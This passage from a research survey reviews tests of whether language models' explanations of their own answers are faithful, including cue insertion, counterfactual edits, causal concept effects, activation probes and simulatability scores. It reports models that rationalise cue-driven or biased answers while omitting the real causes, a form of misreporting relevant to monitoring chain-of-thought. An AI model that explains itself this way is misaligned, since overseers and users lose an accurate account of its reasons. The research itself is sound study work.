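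Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5 on three datasets, inserting random adjectives and adverbs as well as text chosen by a model trained for the purpose. They looked for insertions that changed the model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation. For the worst-performing version on each dataset, they found one for 37 percent of the sentence pairs, 59 percent of the common-sense questions, and 52 percent of the items asking which of two sentences violated common sense. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The method searches for failures, so a longer search would find more. An insertion might also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence.

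Versions of T5 that wrote an explanation to fit a given answer did no worse than versions that wrote one without being given an answer, and in most cases they did slightly better. This counts against the idea that an explanation must be less faithful because it is written after the answer.

In another test, Atanasova and colleagues turned the reasons stated in explanations into a new input and checked whether the model gave the same answer. One explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model answered that the second followed from the first. On the items about violations of common sense, between 23 and 40 percent of explanations failed this test. These failures are more damaging than omissions, because the stated reasons are inconsistent with the model's own answers.

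### Mentioning what matters more than what doesn't

The insertion test checks only half of the omission rule, so an explanation that repeated the whole input would never fail it. The test also counts an insertion only if it changes the model's answer, however much it shifts the probabilities. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent therefore counts, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent does not.

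Siegel and colleagues fixed both problems with what they call the correlational counterfactual test. They first measure how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |probability before − probability after|

In one of their examples, a text says that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the model must judge the sentence "The horses are scrawny." Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.1 for "supported", 0.8 for "neither" and 0.1 for "contradicted". After someone inserts "joyous" before "horses", the probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The changes are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and the TVD is half their sum, or 0.7.

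The score is then the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If *p* is the fraction of insertions that the explanations mention, it works out as

score = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (average TVD when mentioned − average TVD when not mentioned) ÷ standard deviation of TVD

A score of 0 means that a mention tells the reader nothing about whether the word mattered, and higher scores mean that it tells more. Take four insertions, of which only the first two change the answer, and three imaginary explainers:

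| Inserted word | TVD | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyous | 0.7 | mentions | mentions | mentions |
| stout | 0.5 | mentions | omits | mentions |
| brown | 0.1 | omits | mentions | mentions |
| quiet | 0.1 | omits | omits | mentions |

For A, the average TVD is 0.6 for the words it mentions and 0.1 for the others. The standard deviation is about 0.26 and *p* is one half, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.96. For B, the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is about 0.19. C repeats everything, so it passes the original test perfectly, but it has no score here because there are no omitted words to compare with the mentioned ones.

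Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on Meta's Llama 2 models. These are the results for the largest, with 70 billion weights, when it explained after answering:

| Task | Answer-changing words omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

Explanations for the common-sense questions score best on the original test but worst on the correlation, because they repeated much of the question and mentioned unimportant words nearly as often as important ones. All three correlations are positive, so the explanations carried some information about what mattered, but they carried much only on the sentence pairs. The same model scored higher on two of the three tasks when it explained after answering than when it explained first.

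The test is crude because it uses single adjectives and adverbs, doesn't count synonyms, and would give full credit to an explanation that used the right word nonsensically. Changing a whole concept, such as a patient's age, avoids some of these problems.

### "I would have answered differently if ..."

Researchers can also ask the model what edit to the input would have changed its answer. If a model rated a 60-year-old man's risk of heart disease as high, its explanation might be that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have changed the rating to low. Researchers can easily check this claim by giving the model the edited patient description in a new conversation.

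Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets, about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They collected each model's answer for every combination, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each answer. A good explanation of this kind should be valid, meaning the edit changes the answer, and minimal, meaning no smaller edit would.

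When the researchers asked only for an edit that would change the answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid edit every time, yet on the heart disease data its edits overshot the smallest sufficient edit by half the width of the dataset on average. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. That answer is correct but gives almost no information about how large a house must be before the model's prediction changes.

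When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. On the income data, the average share of valid edits fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and datasets, the models found a smallest edit only 15 percent of the time. A patient who acted on such an explanation might reach the stated blood pressure and find that the model still classified their risk as high.

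Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for these failures. One model's answers were stable enough that 91 percent of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Reasoning models could also measure the size of an edit almost perfectly. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek model treated the task as a question about another system's decisions. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21 to 23 percent.

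Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to judge film reviews and pairs of sentences, then to make a minimal edit that would reverse the judgment. On the reviews, the share of edits that worked rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 percent for Qwen. Each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

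The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can reverse a judgment about a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", an edit that would change nearly any classifier's judgment. The success of larger models may therefore show only that they interpret reviews better, not that they predict their own judgments better. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but they could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, a check that was possible with the small datasets.

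The researchers also asked the models to name the words behind a judgment before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. The explanations did not become more faithful, because the edits did not reverse the judgment more reliably. On the film reviews, the largest Llama model reversed the judgment 89 percent of the time with this method and 96 percent when it continued the original conversation.

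A related test checks a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate. If the stated reason is that a certain fact was missing, the experimenter can supply the fact and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this design and compares the effect with that of adding irrelevant text of the same length, since extra text alone might change the decision.

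### What an omission shows

Suppose a note saying "the previous doctor suspects heart disease" changes a model's answer from no to yes, and the explanation cites the patient's flat ST segment but omits the note. The explanation is incomplete in an important way. But the ST segment may also have influenced the answer, since the model might have ignored the note if the heart trace had been normal. Checking this would require changing the trace. A planted-cue test changes only the cue, so it cannot show that the rest of the explanation is uninformative. The cues used by Chua and Evans failed to change most answers, so other considerations must usually have influenced the model's answer.

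Barez and colleagues call an explanation that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading, because the process it describes did not determine the answer. When a model leaves out a shortcut, as in the addition example, they regard the explanation as incomplete but not false, and as useful if someone verifies it. A simple count of omissions does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

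Zaman and Srivastava tested whether reasoning that omits a cue still affects the answer. With three small models, at least 80 percent of the reasoning failed the planted-cue test. They then took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a professor's opinion, but that did not mention the opinion, and attached it to the original question with the opinion removed. The cued answer still became more probable for every model and dataset. The reasoning had carried some of the cue's influence, which is good evidence that the text mattered to the answer, but a reader still could not tell where the argument came from.

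They also sampled many responses to the same question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. When the cue was a black square or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, taking more samples barely raised that chance. Some omissions thus seem to come from brevity, and others from a more persistent cause. Their automatic judge was poor at recognising acknowledgements, but two of their other checks gave the same results when they kept only reasoning that contained no words from the cue.

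In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), the evaluation group METR gave models clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. Some clues were plain and others took work to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had decoded it.

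METR also built a detector, a model that was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and had to classify whether the solver had used one. It correctly classified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that did not. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the reasoning often did not acknowledge. So reasoning can omit a cause and still let a careful reader detect that something was wrong.

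This is convincing for reasoning written before the answer, which is the case METR studied. The solvers could only work through the hard clues in writing, but a model explaining its answer afterward doesn't have to do that work. The detector also had an easier job than a doctor checking a model's diagnosis would. An answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if it lacks a proper derivation, whereas a few ordinary-looking reasons can be enough to support a diagnosis, whether or not they are the model's real reasons.

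### When models stop following the cues

Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, which they call the vanishing signal problem. A planted-cue test can use only the cases where the cue changed the answer. As models improve, misleading cues change fewer of their answers, so the test has fewer cases to use. The remaining cases may also be unusual. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

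Despite this problem, hints still change some answers. Young counted 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, more than a quarter of the runs that contained one. Claude models newer than those in the 2025 study still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint points to a wrong answer. Harder questions produce more of these cases, because a model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway. METR prompted the models it tested to use the clues, which made the situation less natural.

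These tests also don't have to require the answer to change. The correlational test measures any shift in the model's answer probabilities, so a cue that lowers its confidence from 95 to 80 percent still provides data. This requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always give.

Counting the cases where the model keeps its answer is less helpful, because an explanation is correct to leave out a cue that had no effect. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their answers despite a misleading cue 67 to 76 percent of the time, and that many failed to mention the cue even then.

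The more lasting remedy is to change something that ought to affect the answer, such as a patient's age, because a better model will learn to ignore misleading cues such as a professor's mistaken opinion.

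## Comparing the reasons given with the causes of the decision

A planted cue tests an explanation against a single cause. To judge the whole explanation, researchers need to know how much each concept in the input affected the answer, including those the explanation cites. *Walk the Talk?*, by Matton, Ness and colleagues, presents a way to measure this.

In one example, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' traits or skills 85 percent of the time and their ages 62 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations never cited gender in either version.

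### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton and colleagues call their measure causal concept faithfulness and estimate it in five steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and suggests other values for each.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original question and every rewritten one 50 times. The shift in its answers gives each concept's causal effect.
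4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as having influenced the answer.
5. The researchers correlate the causal effects with the citation rates.

For a question *x* and a concept *C*, the definitions are:

CE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over the other possible values of *C*, of D(answers after the change ‖ answers to *x*)

EE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over all values of *C*, of the probability that an explanation implies that *C* influenced the answer

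*F*(*x*) = the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in *x*

CE is the causal concept effect, EE is the explanation-implied effect, and *F* is the faithfulness score. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a set of probabilities has changed. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In practice, Matton and colleagues counted citations only in explanations of the original questions, because an explanation of a rewritten question should not cite a concept that the rewriting removed.

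Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease in 20 percent of its answers. The table shows how changing each of three concepts affects that figure, and how often the explanations cite that concept.

| Concept | "Heart disease" after the change | Causal effect | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 55% | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Blood pressure | 33% | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Cholesterol | 28% | 0.02 | 0.8 |

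For age, the effect is 0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.20) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.30. This is well above the average effect of 0.123, while age's citation rate is well below the average of 0.6. The correlation between effect and citation rate is −0.131 ÷ (0.217 × 0.616), or about −0.98. These explanations nearly always cite the two minor causes but seldom cite age, the major one.

If the citation rates were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the score would be almost exactly 1. Rates of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same score, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers. Explanations can therefore score high even if they rarely mention the main cause. The score can also depend heavily on one concept. In the table, blood pressure and cholesterol are in the right order, but age alone makes the correlation negative.

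Because most questions contain few concepts, Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assumed that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender affects an AI model's answers to several hiring questions, for example, the estimate for another hiring question starts from the assumption that gender matters there too. They pooled the correlations in a similar way, which moves a question's unusual score toward the average for its dataset.

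### What the explanations left out

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The stereotype questions came from a set that Turpin and colleagues had adapted to elicit rationalisations from models. The models wrote their explanations before answering. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent credible intervals.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
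|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All six scores are positive, so the explanations tended to cite the concepts that mattered more. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with any confidence, although the oldest and weakest model scored highest on both sets.

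Individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. When asked who is generally incompetent, all three models nearly always answered that it could not be determined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth evidently helped produce the cautious answer, probably because of safety training, but the explanations attributed that answer to the question's ambiguity. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. A plain correlation of its three effects and citation rates would give −0.50;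 the difference comes from pooling.

When the researchers swapped the men's wealth in the same question, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich, but its explanations did not mention income as a reason. Across the social questions, GPT-3.5's explanations left out this sort of bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often left out the influence of safety measures. So the model with the best score may have made the more harmful kind of omission. Prompting the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

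One of the medical questions resembles the worked example above. A 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder has collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the model must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. Claude always cited her vital signs (0.07) and cited her refusal of treatment (0.10) 96 percent of the time.

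These results depend on GPT-4o's rewrites, which sometimes contained errors, and on changing one concept without affecting another. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If the type of a patient's chest pain and the absence of angina give much the same information, removing only one may leave the answer unchanged. Each would then appear to have no effect, even if together they determined the diagnosis.

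### Necessary factors and sufficient factors

One way to catch such cases is to keep one factor and remove the other changeable information. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to measure a factor's sufficiency, which is how often the decision stays the same. It also measures the factor's necessity, which is how often the decision changes when only that factor changes.

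Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, gave models two tasks: matching 100 invented clients to financial advisers, and rating the risk of 100 invented chatbot prompts. With each decision, the model had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it most and rank them. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4, the last at four levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over these eight settings.

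| | Choosing advisers | Rating prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses that left out a more necessary factor | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses that left out a more sufficient factor | 58.1% | 8.9% |

An omission here means that at least one of the 15 uncited factors scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. This comparison is harsh on the advisers, because with so many uncited factors and only three trials behind each score, noise alone would produce some omissions. Each prompt contained only three or four risky passages, so there was at most one to leave out.

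The errors on the prompts were partly systematic. Models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards more often than any other risk. Harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more, so a reviewer who relied on the citations would have watched for the wrong risk. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors but did not consistently help it rank them. The share of adviser responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest setting.

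Ranking the cited factors by necessity often gave a different order from ranking them by sufficiency. In the adviser task, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. There may therefore be no single list of "the factors that mattered most" for an explanation to match, and researchers should specify which kind of influence a test measures.

### Whether the stated reasons are enough

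Sufficiency is harder to test when an explanation is free text, because the explanation is not a part of the input that can be kept while the rest is removed. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose looking at other inputs that could have had the same explanation. If the explanation is enough to account for the answer, the model should give those inputs the same answer.

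The result then depends on which other inputs the researchers consider. Suppose the explanation for the heart patient is "normal blood pressure", and the model answers no for everyone with normal blood pressure except people over 70. The explanation is sufficient among office workers, because none of them is over 70, but not among nursing home residents. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that unless an explanation determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

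Their solution is to let the model supply the inputs. The model answers a question, explains its answer, and then writes and answers new inputs that fit the explanation. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. The "beliefs" in the paper's title are the model's assumptions about which inputs fit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this arrangement favours the model, yet its explanations were generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better.

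This is evidence that such an explanation is incomplete, but not strong evidence that the stated reasons were false. A model might also fail because it is bad at writing inputs that fit its explanation.

### Looking for the stated reasons inside the model

All the tests described so far involve changing the text a model receives and observing its answer. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) share the objection that such tests ignore the model's inner workings, and they check the stated reasons against the model's activations.

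NeuroFaith tests explanations that a model writes after its answer. A second model first extracts the concepts that the explanation names. The researchers then look for each concept in the activations that the first model computed while answering, in the parts of the network that they think matter for the task. The score is the share of named concepts that turn out to be important:

*F*(*x*, *e*) = number of named concepts with positive importance ÷ number of concepts named

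One version of the test uses two-step questions, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The intermediate answer is Ingmar Bergman, and the final answer is Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers check whether his name also appears in the output of Patchscopes, a tool that has a language model put activations into words. The explanation counts as faithful if the name it gives appears for at least one activation, even if that name is the wrong director's.

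| Model | Correct answers | Faithful when correct | Faithful when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

For every model except the smallest, explanations were more faithful when the answer was correct. Some explanations contradicted the model's activations. One model answered correctly and named the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, while its activations pointed to Noam Chomsky.

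Even when a model answered correctly, Patchscopes found the right intermediate name in its activations only 48 to 65 percent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes take a shortcut from the question to the answer, in which case an explanation that goes through Bergman describes a step that never happened. But Patchscopes may also have missed names that were there. It can also report a name that wasn't there, because the model that puts the activation into words might supply Bergman's name when the activation represents only *Persona*.

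The second version of the test intervenes on the model's activations. For tasks such as sorting news articles by subject, Bhan and colleagues compared texts with and without each concept to estimate a direction for it in the activations. They then subtracted increasing amounts of that direction and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. For correct answers about news, the average share of named concepts that proved important was 54.6 percent for the smallest Gemma model, 96.0 percent for the middle one and 74.0 percent for the largest. On legal documents, Mistral reached 94.8 percent and no Gemma model exceeded 60 percent.

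NeuroFaith checks only the concepts that an explanation names, so these figures are not comparable with the omission rates in cue tests. An explanation that named one real cause and left out five would get a perfect score. NeuroFaith tests whether the stated reasons are real causes, which cue tests cannot do, so a complete assessment would need both.

### What a claim about mechanism requires

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model used it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines this problem for a related question, whether the computation behind a model's explanation of an answer it has already given draws on what caused that answer.

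Eftekharizadeh planted a sentence in multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their later explanations attributed the answer to the expert between 0.4 and 6.4 percent of the time. The computation that produces the explanation may never involve the planted sentence, or it may use the sentence without the explanation mentioning it. We could not determine which by reading more transcripts.

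Eftekharizadeh's standard is that evidence from inside a model should come with a control specific to the variable in question. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about that variable:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering step of a small Qwen model into its explaining step. This shifted the measured output by 0.194, but copying activations from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from elsewhere, whatever the cue, so the shift is weak evidence that the explanation was using information about the cue.

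In the second, a direction in the activations of Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) almost perfectly identified which option the expert had named. Erasing it changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation by only 0.28 percent as much as a different cue would. This effect was still larger than that of erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, the resulting direction, which carried no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

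None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth, smaller model met it on one measure, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control and about twelve times as large as the random one, so its size might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that explanations use the cue. The cue could act through untested parts of the network. The setting is also artificial, since a model sometimes had to justify an answer it would not have chosen.

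By this standard, NeuroFaith's test on two-step questions shows that a concept is present but not that the model used it. The erasure test is better evidence because it changes the model's computation. But even if the change in the answer is statistically significant, erasing an unrelated direction might have changed it just as much.

Eftekharizadeh distinguishes explanations that reuse the computation behind an answer from those that reconstruct a story from the answer alone, and considers the second kind unsound for debugging or for judging a model's reasons. But an explanation could be accurate without reusing any of that computation, for example if the model reread a patient's profile and picked out the same factors again.

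### What behaviour can settle

Eftekharizadeh argues that a model could pass every behavioural test even if its explanation was never based on the cause of its answer. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the addition example, changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 lowers the answer by one whether the model uses a lookup table or carries digits. As long as both methods give correct sums, changing the numbers cannot show which one the model uses.

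Many explanations, however, claim only that certain factors mattered. *Would this change your answer?* treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of internal computation. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error. The names therefore caused most of the errors, however the network processed them.

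For claims of this kind, behaviour is the more direct evidence. If a tool found no trace of a patient's age in the activations, but changing the age reliably reversed the diagnosis, we should conclude that the tool had missed something. Kalyvas and colleagues similarly regard the edits that models propose to their own inputs as useful evidence of what the models rely on, but not as direct access to the models' reasoning.

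Behavioural tests also need to control for wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that such tests rarely measure a model's sensitivity to wording separately. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers, which deals with random variation between runs but not with a model's reaction to the phrasing of an edit. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the risky passage that a model had cited first with one from a contrasting category, the risk rating changed about 71 percent of the time. When they replaced it with a different passage from the *same* category, the rating still changed about 31 percent of the time. Some of those changes may be legitimate, since one threat can be worse than another of the same kind. But anyone who looked only at the first figure would attribute to the category some of the influence that came from the wording.

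## Using explanations to predict what the model does on other inputs

An explanation that names the factors behind a decision also implies how the model will treat other inputs. In a summary of their 2026 study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues imagine a hiring model whose explanation includes the claim that it does not consider gender or race. A reader who believes this will expect the same decision if only the applicant's gender is changed. Prediction tests measure how often such expectations are right, and they require neither a planted cue nor an estimate of each concept's effect.

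### How the test developed

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to free-text explanations. The observer was a copy of T5 trained on the outputs of the model under study. It predicted the model's answer to each question twice, once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation.

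An observer can predict the model's answer even if the explanation is poor. It may guess the answer from the question alone, so Hase and colleagues subtracted the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. The explanation may also give the answer away. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and one option was "exhaustion". The explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An observer can match "exhausted" to that option without learning anything about how the model chose. The researchers estimated that about 85 percent of the explanations people wrote for common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97 percent of those for sentence pairs.

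Hase and colleagues therefore kept the leaking explanations but scored them separately:

score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the rest)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 8 points, but the adjusted score is zero. Explanations written to fit a given answer had higher adjusted scores than explanations written from the question alone. Atanasova and colleagues later found similar results with their insertion test.

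In this design, the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation is about. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* asked the observer to predict the model's answer to a different question, which an explanation is less likely to give away. But it measured the observer's accuracy only with the explanation, so a good score might have come from lucky or well-informed guessing. Language models also wrote the new questions, and some were too different from the originals. In one example, the model's explanation was that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The new question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

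### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues combined new inputs with the subtraction that Hase and colleagues had used. Their test has four steps:

1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar new question. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
3. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.
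4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. The explanations removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the predictor did worse with the explanations than without them.

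NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the possible improvement, which changes some comparisons considerably. Explanations from the smallest Gemma 3 model and from Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, 6.3 and 7.4 points. But predictors were already much more accurate on Claude without explanations (74.0 percent against 63.8), so Claude's NSG is 28.4 percent and Gemma's is 17.5 percent. When accuracy without explanations is very high, the divisor is small and NSG becomes unstable.

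The choice of new questions matters as much as the formula. Six of the seven datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing campaign. Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and turned each record into a short description. They paired each record with others from the same table that differed in at most two features, and ensured that these neighbours had a mix of true outcomes.

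They used existing records because edited ones can be impossible. Applied to the breast cancer data, the method of Matton and colleagues produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Existing records avoid most such contradictions and let two features change together. However, not all the records describe real people. The employee data are synthetic, and the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains computer-generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

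### What the explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues ran the study in January 2026 on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Five predictors (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) predicted the models' answers, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows six of the models, including those with the lowest and highest NSG.

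| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors work out what each model would do on other inputs. With explanations from the best of them, predictors made about a third fewer errors but were still wrong almost one time in five.

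Bigger models did not always explain themselves better. Among the six Qwen models, NSG rose with each increase in size, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a small Gemma model scored highest overall. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. The explanations that Qwen models wrote for users were more useful than the reasoning they wrote beforehand, which was more than five times as long. The important factors may have been harder to find in the longer text, while the explanation prompt requested them directly.

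The models also rated their confidence in each diagnosis as high, medium or low. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. Yet the confident diagnoses were no more likely to be correct. The proprietary models showed this pattern, but results for the small open ones were mixed.

The type of question affected NSG more than the model did. Average NSG ranged from 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. On the dilemmas, the explanations of every Gemma model and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. The Gemma model with 12 billion weights had an NSG of −30.4 percent on the dilemmas but 33.7 percent overall. In a smaller trial on questions about social stereotypes, the largest Gemma model scored 2.9 percent and the largest Qwen model 9.4 percent.

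Mayne and colleagues consider the low score on dilemmas consistent with Matton and colleagues' earlier evidence that models are less faithful on ethical matters. It is not obvious that the findings agree, because all three models Matton and colleagues tested scored higher on social questions than on medical ones. The two studies may be measuring different things. When a dilemma has equal numbers of deaths on both sides, a model has little basis for choosing, so a small unstated preference can determine its answer.

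### How high the score could go

Some prediction errors occur because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which makes perfect prediction impossible. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the new questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gave each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor's NSG was 77.8 percent, compared with a measured 35.6 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 91.0 percent, compared with 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

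The rest of the shortfall may not be due to unfaithfulness either. An explanation of one decision cannot cover every similar case. A faithful explanation may include a patient's normal blood pressure as a reassuring sign without indicating whether high blood pressure would have reversed the diagnosis, so the predictor has to guess. Consistent with this, Qwen3-32B's NSG fell as the researchers let the new record differ from the original in up to three and then up to five features.

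An explanation that truthfully reports uncertainty also gets no credit on this test. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the format required a choice. That may be true, but the predictor still has to name one answer to the next dilemma. To check the claim, researchers would need to ask GPT-5.2 the same question repeatedly and see whether its choices varied.

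### Explanations that misled every predictor

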